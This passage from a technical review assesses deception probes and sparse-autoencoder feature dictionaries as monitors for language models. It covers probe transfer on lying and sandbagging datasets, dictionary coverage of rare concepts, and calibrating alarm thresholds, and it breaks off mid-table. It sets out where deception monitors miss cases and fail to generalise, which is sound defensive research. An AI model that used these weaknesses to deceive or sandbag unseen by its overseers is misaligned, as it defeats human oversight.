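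The probe that scored best of 16 on half of a dataset also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. The differences between probes are therefore largely real rather than luck, but choosing the best one still used labels from the same dataset.

Some of the best matches between training prompts and test data make sense in hindsight. Training a probe on prompts about giving convenient answers under pressure raised the AUROC on one part of MASK from 0.374 to 0.697. Prompts about concealment worked best for sandbagging, although they raised the AUROC only from 0.518 to 0.657. Both matches were identified from the results.

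Their next test does count as a forecast. They predicted that the probe trained for each of the 16 kinds of deception would do well on a new dataset for that kind, in which a prompt told the model either to engage in the behaviour or not to. The matching probe ranked among the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and beat the standard probe in 12 of 16.

The evidence for matching is weaker than these counts suggest. For evasion, hoaxes and forgery, many of the probes scored highly, so a mismatched probe would often have done well too. The new datasets also resemble the training data in that an instruction determines whether the model deceives. The paper concludes that developers who know the type of deception in advance can reach the higher average. The synthetic test gives this some support, but nobody has made such a prediction for the ten original datasets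 and then checked it.

### Lies the model chose to tell

Instructed-pairs probes learn from off-policy data, since the researchers supply the statements. Natural examples of many behaviours are rare, so developers often have little choice but to use such data. In *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025), Kirch and colleagues studied how it affects probes for eight behaviours. Their early measurement was how well these probes did on test cases that gave the model an incentive to show the behaviour, and success on these cases predicted success on on-policy data.

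This kind of measurement is useful because a developer can often construct an incentive before any natural examples turn up. But Kirch and colleagues covered only eight behaviours, and they found the link by comparing results they already had. They used it to predict that off-policy probes for deception and sandbagging may fail in real monitoring, a prediction that still needs to be tested. They also found that a change of subject matter or setting hurt performance more than off-policy training did.

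Hopkins and colleagues trained detectors on lies that the model chose to tell (on-policy data), but these detectors did not recognise new kinds of lie. On those lies, the fine-tuned Gemma 3 models barely beat the same models without fine-tuning. This suggests that off-policy data is not the main problem.

Early progress in training did not predict performance on new types of lie. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and it did not carry over. Combining several datasets did not help either. Larger models simply prompted with a question about lying often did better than the fine-tuned detectors, and Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. However, some of the test settings were easy to judge from the full transcript because the system prompt told the model to lie.

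A detector trained on cases where the model denied being able to work with images made of text characters also worked on cases where it deliberately played chess badly. In both, the model pretended to lack an ability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Hopkins and colleagues concluded that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories of lie.

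This conclusion was drawn from the finished results without a numerical measure of similarity, so a developer can't yet use it to predict anything. A developer could turn it into a forecast fairly easily, for example by measuring how well a word-count classifier distinguishes the training data from each candidate test set, then predicting that transfer will be worst where the two are easiest to tell apart, before scoring the probe.

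### Expectations about layers and kinds of lie

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) is a collection of test sets for lie detectors. The lies differ in the model's reason for lying and in their subject, such as the world, the model itself or something the user has revealed. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports that detectors that worked in one of these settings often failed in another, particularly when nothing in the transcript revealed the lie.

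Moustafa and colleagues began with four expectations, based partly on earlier research. They expected fabrications to be easier to detect than omissions or exaggerations, and probes about two thirds of the way through a model to outperform probes at an early layer. They also expected more complex probes to outperform linear ones, and the features of a sparse autoencoder to work at least as well as ordinary activations.

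Probes were trained on 1,000 examples from DolusChat and tested on four parts of Liars' Bench. The table shows the linear probe's AUROCs on Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the score of a probe trained on half of the test set, using activations from a follow-up question about deception.

| What the model lies about | Early layer | Later layer | Trained on the test set, later layer |
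|---|---|---|---|
| A fact about itself, on instruction | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it has hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The later layer was better on the first two test sets and no better, or much worse, on the other two. Neither more complex probes nor autoencoder features helped consistently. The linear probe averaged 0.47 over both layers and all four test sets, compared with 0.42 for a probe that also used products of activation entries and 0.48 for one designed to separate truth from grammatical negation.

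The kinds of lie had no stable order of difficulty. At the early layer, exaggerations made the best training data for one test set, fabrications for another and omissions for a third. Training on all three kinds together was never best. Moustafa and colleagues used only two layers and did no significance tests, so small differences mean little. But a fall from 0.64 to 0.31 is hard to reconcile with a general rule that later layers work better.

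The scores of 0.13 and 0.14 are so far below chance that reversing the probe's output would give about 0.86, but a developer needs labels from the new data to know to reverse it. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a plain fabrication and a denial of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. They also acknowledge that the large difference between the training data and the test prompts probably contributed to the low scores.

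In the original Liars' Bench study, a different probe also failed on this kind of lie, with an AUROC of 0.12 on Llama 3.3 70B. That earlier result would have been a better guide than the expectation about layers, although the reversal was much milder on Gemma 2 27B, where the linear probe scored 0.35. If a published probe fails on a certain kind of lie, a developer therefore has some reason to expect a new probe to do badly on it too.

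*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) examines why probes that score above 0.96 on clean benchmarks collapse when the data change. It tests several accounts of how Gemma 3 models encode deception, including as a single direction, as a space of several directions, and merely as a by-product of the model's uncertainty. These accounts are meant to explain failures, but a correct one might eventually help predict them.

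### Directions that a judge expects to transfer

The high scores in the last column of the table indicate that the information was often available but the probes had learned the wrong direction. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to choose better directions in advance. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using Apollo Research's role-playing scenarios, then tested them on two datasets based on insider trading and one on sandbagging.

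Yoo and Skapars calculated the principal components of the training activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They kept the first 100. For each one, they gave a language model the eight training examples that scored highest along the direction and the eight that scored lowest. The language model described the difference and rated from 1 to 10 how likely it was to carry over to other settings. No component was rated above 6. They kept the 19 that received a 6 in two separate runs, then trained a probe using only those.

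On the first insider-trading set, this raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881. Choosing components with the help of test labels gave 0.929, so the language model recovered 78% of the possible gain:

(0.881 − 0.706) / (0.929 − 0.706) ≈ 0.78

On sandbagging, the score rose only from 0.606 to 0.662, while choosing with test labels gave 0.832. On the second insider-trading set, the ordinary probe already reached 0.874, which left too little room for improvement to compare methods.

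The language model had no access to test data, so this counts as a forecast. It also did better than two simpler rules for choosing components. Taking the 19 components with the most variance gave much lower scores on the first insider-trading set and on sandbagging. Ranking the components by how heavily the original probe relied on them gave roughly the same results as the original probe, so the probe's own weights did not predict which of its directions would transfer.

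But only two of the three test sets were informative, and all the results come from one model and one training set. Yoo and Skapars chose the layer because an earlier study found it gave the best transfer between datasets. They did not compare the language model's choice with random sets of 19 components, which would have shown how much of the gain came from using fewer components. A probe on the 81 rejected components did worse on every test set, so the language model's choice probably helped.

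### Circuit graphs that predict accuracy by layer

The strongest numerical link between early measurements and performance on new data comes from Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*. They trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness at every layer of Gemma 2 2B. For each probe, they traced which internal features raised its score on a given prompt and how those features influenced one another. They summarised the resulting graph with 35 statistics, such as how much a few features dominate.

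A model trained on these statistics predicted the probes' accuracy with a rank correlation of 0.91 and explained 84% of the variance. These results are based on about 100 combinations of concept and layer. A baseline that predicted each layer's average accuracy across the concepts had a rank correlation of only 0.08. In high-accuracy layers, a few strong features tended to have most of the influence.

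However, Palit and colleagues tested only whether the graphs predict accuracy on held-out examples from the same datasets, not on data from elsewhere. They also split their data by combination of concept and layer, so the prediction for a toxicity probe at one layer could draw on toxicity probes at neighbouring layers, whose graphs often overlap heavily. Leaving out a whole concept would be a stricter test.

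The paper suggests that the graphs could show, without a probe or labels, how well a layer encodes a concept. But each graph starts from the direction of a probe trained on labeled examples. Once a developer has the labels, measuring the probe's accuracy on held-out examples is much simpler than building a graph.

The individual features may be more useful for prediction than the overall statistics. Two features in the first layer, one for insults about people's mental capacity and one for expletives and slurs, accounted for much of the toxicity probe's score. An important feature for truthfulness responded to place names, because the dataset contains many statements about where cities are. A developer could predict from this that the toxicity probe will miss politely worded abuse and that the truthfulness probe will do worse on other subjects. Palit and colleagues didn't test such predictions,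 but a few dozen examples would be enough to test them.

### How much of the activations a property explains

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) proposes checks for whether a property is a major part of a model's activations or just one of many things that a probe can extract. They tested these checks on vision models, using computer-generated scenes in which they knew the exact position of every object.

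Their first check, reverse predictivity, turns an ordinary probe around and measures how much of the activations the properties explain:

R²ᵣₑᵥ = 1 − E‖h − Wz − μ‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²

Here h is the activation vector, z the list of properties, Wz + μ the best linear prediction of h from z, and E an average over examples. The second check tests whether the main directions of variation follow the properties. The third tests a probe trained on scenes in one visual style on scenes in another.

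The third check is itself a transfer test, so a developer needs to know whether the first two predict its result. Kutluozen and colleagues ran the style test on one pretrained model and on copies of it with random weights. The pretrained model did better on all three checks. Its average correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles, while that of the random-weight copies fell from 0.51 to 0.23. This comparison has too few cases to establish that reverse predictivity foretells transfer.

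The simulation provides evidence against a simple link between reverse predictivity and performance on new data. At some network sizes, networks trained without a penalty on large weights had a reverse predictivity of about 0.7, while those trained with a strong penalty stayed close to 1. Both kinds did equally well on data outside the training range.

A monitor can work well even if the label explains little of the variance in activations. Suppose an activation vector has 1,000 independent entries, each with a variance of 1, and deception shifts the mean of one entry from −3 to 3. If half the answers are deceptive, this shift adds 9 to the total variance, so the label explains 9/1,009 of it, or about 0.9%. A probe that reads this entry still has an AUROC above 0.9999. It will work equally well on new data if deception causes the same shift there.

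Kutluozen and colleagues describe the checks as necessary conditions for a representation dominated by the chosen properties, so a low score rules out such a representation, but the checks can't establish one. Deception is unlikely to dominate a language model's activations, so a deception probe would probably get a low score whether or not it transferred.

### Removing the direction that a probe reads

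Researchers often support a probe with an intervention. They remove its direction from the activations while the model runs and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If ŵ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation vector is

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

A large change after removing a probe's direction is supposed to show that the model needs the information the probe reads, and a small change that it doesn't. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that the removal usually leaves the information in place. Jiang trained small networks on formal tasks, such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones, then removed a probe's direction and trained a new probe on what remained. In 58 of 60 cases, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

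For example, suppose the activation vector is h = (y, y), so both entries contain the label y, and the probe reads the first. Removing the probe's direction gives h′ = (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read the second entry. The model's behaviour will change if it relied on the first entry, but not if it relied on the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs the label.

Jiang therefore repeated the procedure, removing one direction after another until new probes did no better than chance or 100 directions had been removed. On two of the tasks, removing a single direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9%. Removing all the directions found this way reduced it by 78 to 98%, measured relative to chance, in nine of ten combinations of task and network. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 4%.

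Even this stronger test provides little evidence about transfer. It measures whether a model depends on certain information in the data at hand, but a monitor can work with information that the model never uses. Two equally accurate probes could also behave differently on new data. In the example with two entries, if a change of setting disturbs only the first entry, a probe on that entry fails while a probe on the second keeps working.

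Jiang also looked for patterns across layers. In the pretrained models, a probe was most accurate at a different layer from the one where removing its direction did the most damage. The best layers for probes also changed with the task, and Jiang reports that an attempt to use this pattern for prediction failed. Moustafa and colleagues likewise found that the better layer depended on the kind of lie.

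### How many test sets a forecast needs

Suppose a developer uses an early measurement to predict the order of a probe's scores on several test sets. With three test sets there are six possible orders, so a useless measurement would get the order exactly right one time in six. With five there are 120, so a perfect prediction is much less likely to happen by chance.

The test sets also have to be reasonably independent, because a measurement that happens to suit one scenario can seem to succeed twice if two test sets share that scenario. Five of the ten datasets in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* come from MASK, and two of the three that Yoo and Skapars used share an insider-trading scenario.

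A developer could run a better test with existing public datasets by choosing one measurement, such as the language model's ratings of components or the similarity between datasets, and writing down the predicted order before scoring any probes. Training the probes takes little effort, so most of the work would go into finding at least five test sets from unrelated sources with labels the developer trusts.

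## What can be foretold about feature dictionaries

A developer planning a probe already has labelled examples and can base a forecast on them. A feature dictionary learns without labels, so the developer has to ask first whether it will contain a feature for the target, and then whether that feature will fire on every instance of the target.

### How training assigns features

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder computes the feature strengths cᵢ, and its decoder rebuilds the activation vector x from them:

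cᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, scaled to length 1, and a feature fires when its strength is above zero. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the strengths. Some newer designs drop this penalty, including TopK, which keeps only the k strongest features for each token.

This objective makes no reference to deception or any other target. A concept gets a feature only if having one lowers the loss. Suppose a concept is present at a share p of all tokens, where it adds a vector of length a to the activations in a direction that nothing else uses. Without a feature for it, the squared error on those tokens is a². With a feature that fires at strength c, the loss there is (a − c)² + λc, which is lowest at c = a − λ/2. Averaged over all tokens, the feature saves

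p(a − λ/2)²

If two concepts are represented equally strongly but one is a thousand times rarer, a feature for the rarer one reduces the training loss by only a thousandth as much. Because the number of features is fixed, training tends to produce features for concepts that are common or strongly represented.

### Frequency and the size of the dictionary

The best evidence on coverage comes from Anthropic's 2024 paper *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which describes three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. About 2%, 35% and 65% of these features, respectively, were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. This left the largest dictionary with about 12 million live features.

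Anthropic's researchers looked for features for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. For each concept, they gave Claude a prompt containing it and took the five features that fired most strongly on its last token. Claude then described what each feature responded to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. The researchers compared the results with how often each concept's name occurred in text like the dictionary's training data.

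Concepts with common names nearly always had a feature, and those with very rare names usually had none. In each dictionary, the frequency at which a concept became more likely than not to have a feature was slightly below

1 / (number of live features)

The curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided after adjustment for the number of live features. A developer can therefore use a concept's frequency to forecast how many live features a dictionary would need to represent it. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live features.

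Suppose a developer wants a feature for strategic deception by the model, and such deception occurs at one token in 50 million of the dictionary's training text. The rule calls for about 50 million live features, four times as many as in Anthropic's largest dictionary. If 65% of the features were dead, as in that dictionary, the developer would need 50/0.35 ≈ 143 million features in total. The developer could instead keep 12 million live features and add examples of deception to the training text until it occurred about once in 12 million tokens.

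This calculation is weakest in its assumed frequency. Anthropic's researchers tested concepts named by a single word, but counting words can't measure how often strategic deception occurs. Text about lying is common in novels and news reports, so even a small dictionary should have features for it. Text in which the model itself deceives someone may be almost absent. A developer who searches a dictionary for deception is therefore likely to find a feature for the topic, and Anthropic's researchers warn that knowing about lies is different from lying.

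Later studies support the idea that frequency matters, though they don't test the exact rule. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), dictionaries for an image model had no feature for purple underparts, a trait of very few birds in the photographs. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) addresses the problem with specialised dictionaries meant to capture rare concepts from a chosen domain.

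Adding examples of the target to a dictionary's training data doesn't always help. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) wanted features that detect harmful intent in users' requests. Training the dictionary further on chat conversations made its features better detectors. Adding the prompts from the detection task to that training made no significant difference.

A concept without its own feature may still be recoverable from several others. In Anthropic's example, a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state could together identify New York City. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, studied dictionaries using sentences whose tense, voice, sentiment and subject matter were known. Most features responded to only one of these concepts, but a classifier's accuracy generally kept rising until it used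 about 10 features. Choosing and weighting 10 features takes labelled examples, which a developer could also use to train an ordinary probe.

### Features that miss instances

A monitor has to fire when the target is present and stay silent otherwise. Anthropic's researchers mainly tested the second requirement, by having Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 passages on which a feature had fired. The passages that most strongly activated a Golden Gate Bridge feature almost all mentioned the bridge, while other bridges and tourist attractions activated it more weakly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most passages that activate this feature have nothing to do with the bridge. The feature's name is accurate only for activations above a high threshold.

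The researchers found it harder to measure how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present, because they had no unbiased way to generate text about a concept. The usual interpretability score doesn't measure this. In a common version, a language model describes a feature using the examples that activate it most strongly. A second model uses the description to sort 100 passages, 50 that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't, and the score is the second model's accuracy.

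Suppose a feature fires on 10% of deceptive passages and on nothing else. The 50 activating passages are all deceptive, and practically none of the 50 random passages are, because deception is rare. The second model can separate the two groups perfectly, so the feature scores 1.0, even though it would miss 90% of deceptive passages if used as a monitor.

Training can produce such gaps through feature absorption. Suppose that financial deception activates two perpendicular directions, one for deception in general and one for financial deception, each at strength 1. Representing them with two separate features would incur a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them could reconstruct the same vector at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favours a dictionary whose general deception feature does not activate on financial deception.

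Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, measured how often features miss their concepts by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Many of these fire only when a more general feature does. The researchers trained several kinds of dictionary, each with 4,096 features, and scored them by F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best dictionaries reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes trained with labels reached 0.974. Letting more features fire at once raised recall (the detection rate) but lowered precision (the share of alarms that are correct).

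The dictionaries' score leaves out every concept they failed to learn, because the benchmark grades each dictionary feature on the known feature it matches best. A dictionary's 4,096 features can match at most a quarter of the 16,384 known features. The probes' average covers only the 4,096 most frequent known features, so neither score shows how well either method would do on a rare target. But every concept in these data is a linear direction by design, which is the case sparse autoencoders are built for, so their shortfall here can't come from a model that represents concepts in some other way.

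### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Developers often judge a dictionary by explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that its reconstructions reproduce. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a high value means the dictionary has found the right features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and gave each dictionary 3,200 features too.

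When the known features varied widely in frequency, all four kinds of dictionary explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so a dictionary can rebuild much of the data without learning the rest.

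Dictionaries can also miss features that aren't rare. When all 3,200 features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but another design, BatchTopK, recovered only three while explaining about 67% of the variance. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, the designs with the best reconstruction and the best features were different, and each did poorly on the other measure, so a developer who chose between them by explained variance would have picked the worse detector.

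Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a further problem with the measure in real models. A few entries of a model's activation vectors can be enormous at certain tokens, so that most of the variance lies along a single direction. A dictionary that rebuilds this direction well gets a high score whatever it does elsewhere. If the direction holds a share w of the variance, then approximately

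unexplained share outside the direction = reported unexplained share / (1 − w)

In GPT-2, the dominant direction accounts for 97% of the activation variance (w = 0.97). The dictionaries explained 99.6% of the total variance, so they left about 0.004/0.03 ≈ 13% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the dictionaries explained a reported 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. A developer can measure w from a sample of activations before training a dictionary.

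The dominant direction also distorts measurements of which features matter. Researchers often rank features by how much removing each one worsens the model's text predictions. Delisle and Tan trained several dictionaries on the same activations with different random seeds and checked whether the top 50 features of one had a close match in another. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random. Across ten models, the share of top features with a match correlated with w at −0.93. In two Gemma 2 models, which had the lowest w, 87% and 92% of the top features had a match.

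Delisle and Tan then removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, features became more reproducible, with the share of top features that had a match rising to between 73% and 99.5%. Reconstruction outside the dominant direction also improved, by as much as a third in Qwen. But when they trained classifiers on 20 features from each dictionary for four text-classification tasks, the average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model.

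### Dictionaries that are partly random

If a quality score measures whether a dictionary has learned real concepts, a dictionary with random parts should score much lower. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B with three partly random versions of dictionaries with 73,728 features. One version kept the decoder's directions at their random starting values, another let them move only slightly, and a third kept the encoder's weights random. The table shows results for the BatchTopK design. Detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the features most closely linked to a concept, such as a text's language or sentiment. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about something, such as a city's country, without altering others.

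| Dictionary | Explained variance | Detection, one feature | Detection, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

On interpretability, the fully trained dictionary scored 0.90 and the best partly random one scored 0.87. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current scores can't show that a dictionary has learned meaningful features. A dictionary has so many features that some will match a simple concept by chance.

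The results still show some benefit from training. Across three layers from two models, trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons of single-feature detection. The main comparisons pair the trained dictionary with whichever baseline did best on each test, and no single baseline matched it on all of them. The strongest baseline was also only partly random, because its directions could change as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. That allows a similarity of about 0.6 with any chosen concept, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of around 0.02.

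Counts of covered concepts should also be compared with those from an untrained dictionary. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies vectors that summarise places on the Earth's surface, and counts the classes that at least one feature can detect. At an AUROC threshold of 0.60, a trained dictionary covered 140 classes and an untrained one covered 120. At 0.65, the counts were 116 and 88. These results come from single training runs, but they suggest that a lenient threshold makes an untrained dictionary look nearly as good as a trained one. A monitor would need a much higher AUROC than either threshold.

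### Comparisons with ordinary probes

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the two methods on harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. Their training data included harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. They added jailbreak text to some harmful requests and turned others into harmless tasks, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. The final test used other collections of requests, new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks.

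An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out data and 0.999 on the new data. The best single dictionary feature couldn't fit the training data. A classifier with about 20 features could, and it did well on held-out examples, but it was clearly worse than the probe on the new data. Training the dictionary further on chats closed only about half the gap. The team had expected the classifier to do better than the probe on the new data, because with few features it should have less room to learn shortcuts.

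The probe succeeded, but Wang and colleagues' probes, which were also trained on Alpaca, missed most harmful requests in new datasets. DeepMind's training data included harmless tasks with harmful wording, which made wording alone a weaker predictor of the label. This may explain part of the difference. The scores also aren't directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed threshold.

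The DeepMind team could not tell why the dictionary did worse. It may have failed to learn the model's concept of harmful intent. Or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no single feature for it, but a probe could still combine many small clues.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, compares classifiers built on dictionary features with ordinary methods on a wide variety of datasets and under difficult conditions, such as few or unreliable labels. The dictionary classifiers did better on some datasets, but logistic regression on the activations did better on average in every condition. Kantamneni and colleagues also combined the two kinds of classifier, which could help if the two make different mistakes, but found no consistent gain over combinations of ordinary methods alone.

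### The case for dictionaries

Many researchers use dictionaries mainly to find things they didn't know to look for, including faults in their data, rather than to build better classifiers. The DeepMind team found that one of the features that best separated its harmful and harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless requests from Alpaca contained questions, and the harmful ones were all instructions. The team corrected this and other differences in format before training its final probes, so the dictionary contributed to the probe's near-perfect result.

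A developer can use a dictionary this way very early, before collecting any activations from the model to be monitored. A published dictionary for another model will do, because the aim is to inspect the text. A dictionary may not even be necessary, since Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults by training an ordinary probe and reading its highest-scoring passages from a large general text collection.

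Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thinks the classifiers' failure in the DeepMind experiment is weak evidence against the dictionary, because even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that work better on new data. He thinks interpretability is mostly valuable for "enabling oversight of cognition, despite not having data that isolates that cognition". For example, it may be hard to collect data that distinguish a model that gives the answer it believes from one that gives the answer its user believes.

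His main example is a classifier that identifies people's professions from their biographies, trained on data in which gender also predicts profession. Marks and colleagues inspected the features that influenced the classifier and removed those related to gender. They did this without a dataset in which gender and profession varied independently. A developer who had such a dataset could simply retrain the classifier on it, so the method matters most where nobody can build such a dataset.

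Researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks acknowledges that this makes him less confident the method will work on harder problems, but he maintains that few other methods could even be tried on them. One respondent questioned whether the situation would arise in practice, since a developer willing to put so much effort into interpretability could put it into creating data instead.

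Mueller and colleagues provide some support for Marks. Their probes identified concepts better than any dictionary until the correlation between two concepts in the training data exceeded about 0.9. One kind of dictionary, trained on the differences between pairs of sentences, performed just as well when the correlation was complete. In Apollo Research's instructed pairs, the instruction and the label are also completely correlated. However, Mueller and colleagues tested only four simple concepts, and they used labelled sentences to pick the best feature from each dictionary for scoring. A developer without such labels would have to pick the feature by reading descriptions.

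### What to measure before relying on a dictionary

For a concept with a common name, the developer can start by comparing the concept's frequency with the number of live features in the dictionary. This takes little more than a word count and gives a reasonable forecast of whether the dictionary has a feature for the concept. For a target like strategic deception, the same comparison is mostly a reason not to expect a feature.

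The next measurement requires a dictionary and a pilot probe. The DeepMind team trained one linear probe on the original activations and another on the dictionary's reconstructions. With the published dictionary, the reconstructions lowered the AUROC by 0.0018 on held-out data and by 0.048 on new data. The dictionary had therefore discarded information that mattered mainly outside the training distribution. A large drop means the dictionary will fall short however carefully the developer chooses its features, but a small drop doesn't guarantee that any one feature will work.

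If a promising feature exists, the most useful score is its detection rate on a few dozen varied, labelled instances, at a threshold that keeps false alarms acceptable. The developer should compare this score with those of an ordinary probe trained on similar data and the best feature of an untrained dictionary of the same size. Checking whether the feature reappears in a second training run can show whether it depended on the random seed, but even a feature that reappears every time can miss most of the target.

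Explained variance and average interpretability scores can reveal a failed training run, but neither predicts whether a dictionary will detect a particular target. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post on Kantamneni and colleagues' results, also cautions that reconstruction quality may be a poor guide to usefulness on real tasks, even though newer designs have improved reconstruction. A developer choosing between published dictionaries would learn more from testing each on the target than from comparing their published scores.

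## From a good ranking to a usable alarm

The number of false alarms an operator can handle limits where the threshold can be set, for both probes and dictionary features. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, about 100 of them harmful, and its staff can review 500 alarms a day. The false-alarm rate has to stay below about 0.05%. A monitor that catches 95% of harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day and 95 correct ones.

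AUROC depends very little on performance at such a low false-alarm rate. It is the area under the plot of detection rate against false-alarm rate, and false-alarm rates below 0.05% contribute at most 0.0005 to that area. A monitor that catches nothing at a false-alarm rate of 0.05% can therefore have an AUROC of 0.9995.

### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

To set a threshold, a developer scores harmless calibration cases and picks a value that few of their scores exceed. With too few cases, the threshold may look safe only by luck. Gao uses a standard statistical argument to calculate the minimum number of cases.

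Let α be the false-alarm budget and δ the accepted chance that the real false-alarm rate exceeds it. The most cautious threshold that m calibration cases can supply is their highest score, with an alarm only for scores above it. Let s be the score that a share α of all harmless cases exceed. The threshold is too low only if every calibration case scores below s. Each one does so with probability 1 − α, so for independent cases

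P(threshold too low) = (1 − α)ᵐ

This must be at most δ. Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because log(1 − α) is negative, gives

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For α = δ = 0.05, the right side is 58.4, so the developer needs 59 cases. With δ still at 0.05, a 10% budget requires 29 cases, a 1% budget requires 299, and the 0.05% budget in the example above requires 5,990.

With more cases, the developer can use a lower threshold and catch more. The r-th highest score is safe enough if

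Σₖ₌₀ʳ⁻¹ C(m, k) αᵏ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ᵏ ≤ δ

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from m. The sum is the chance that fewer than r calibration cases score above s. With 100 cases and a 5% budget, r can be at most 2. A developer might instead choose the sixth-highest score, because exactly 5 of the 100 cases exceed it, but the real rate would then be over budget 62% of the time.

The formula assumes that the calibration cases are independent and come from the same distribution as the harmless cases that arise in use. It does not predict how much the monitor will catch.

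A method that makes this kind of calculation may return no threshold. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested one such method on probes that predict when a robot will fail. Depending on the error rates requested, the method returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 runs. A simpler method always returned a threshold, but it met its false-alarm target in only 57 to 71% of runs on familiar tasks and at most 21% on new ones.

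### False alarms over many steps

An AI agent may take many steps to finish a task, and a monitor that scores each step has many chances to raise a false alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a typical rule, which applies one fixed threshold at every step and raises an alarm the first time a score crosses it. If each harmless step has a false-alarm rate p and the steps are independent, the rate for a task with n steps is

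1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a monitor has a 5% false alarm rate per step, and false alarms are independent across steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 22.6% over five steps, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty. To keep that chance at 5% for a ten-step task, the developer would have to limit the per-step rate to about 0.51%.

Real steps are rarely independent. If all the steps in a task trigger alarms together, the rate for the task stays at 5%, and if no task has more than one alarm, it reaches 50%. The developer can avoid guessing how alarms overlap by taking the highest score in each harmless task and using those scores to set the threshold. Each calibration case is then a whole task, so 59 steps from six tasks count as six cases.

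### Gao's four monitors

Gao applied these calculations to the four targets used earlier to compare text with activations. Gao calls the three levels of claim representation accessibility (the probe ranks unseen examples well), restricted predictive value (activations also improve on a competitive text monitor) and alarm-policy validity. Alarm-policy validity also requires the developer to have fixed what counts as one case, set the threshold on separate data and stated the burden alarms impose. Measured false alarms must stay within budget, and there must be enough positive cases to judge detection. Gao also required the monitor to catch at least 80% of positive cases, a project rule that other developers might set differently. The table shows the false-alarm rate and then the detection rate, in per cent, at thresholds set for budgets of 5% and 10%.

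| Target | Monitor | AUROC | Harmless calibration cases | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes request | Text and activations | 0.957 | 69 | 0.7 / 64.2 | 2.3 / 74.2 |
| Refusal | Text and activations | 0.935 | 372 | 2.4 / 71.9 | 9.1 / 78.2 |
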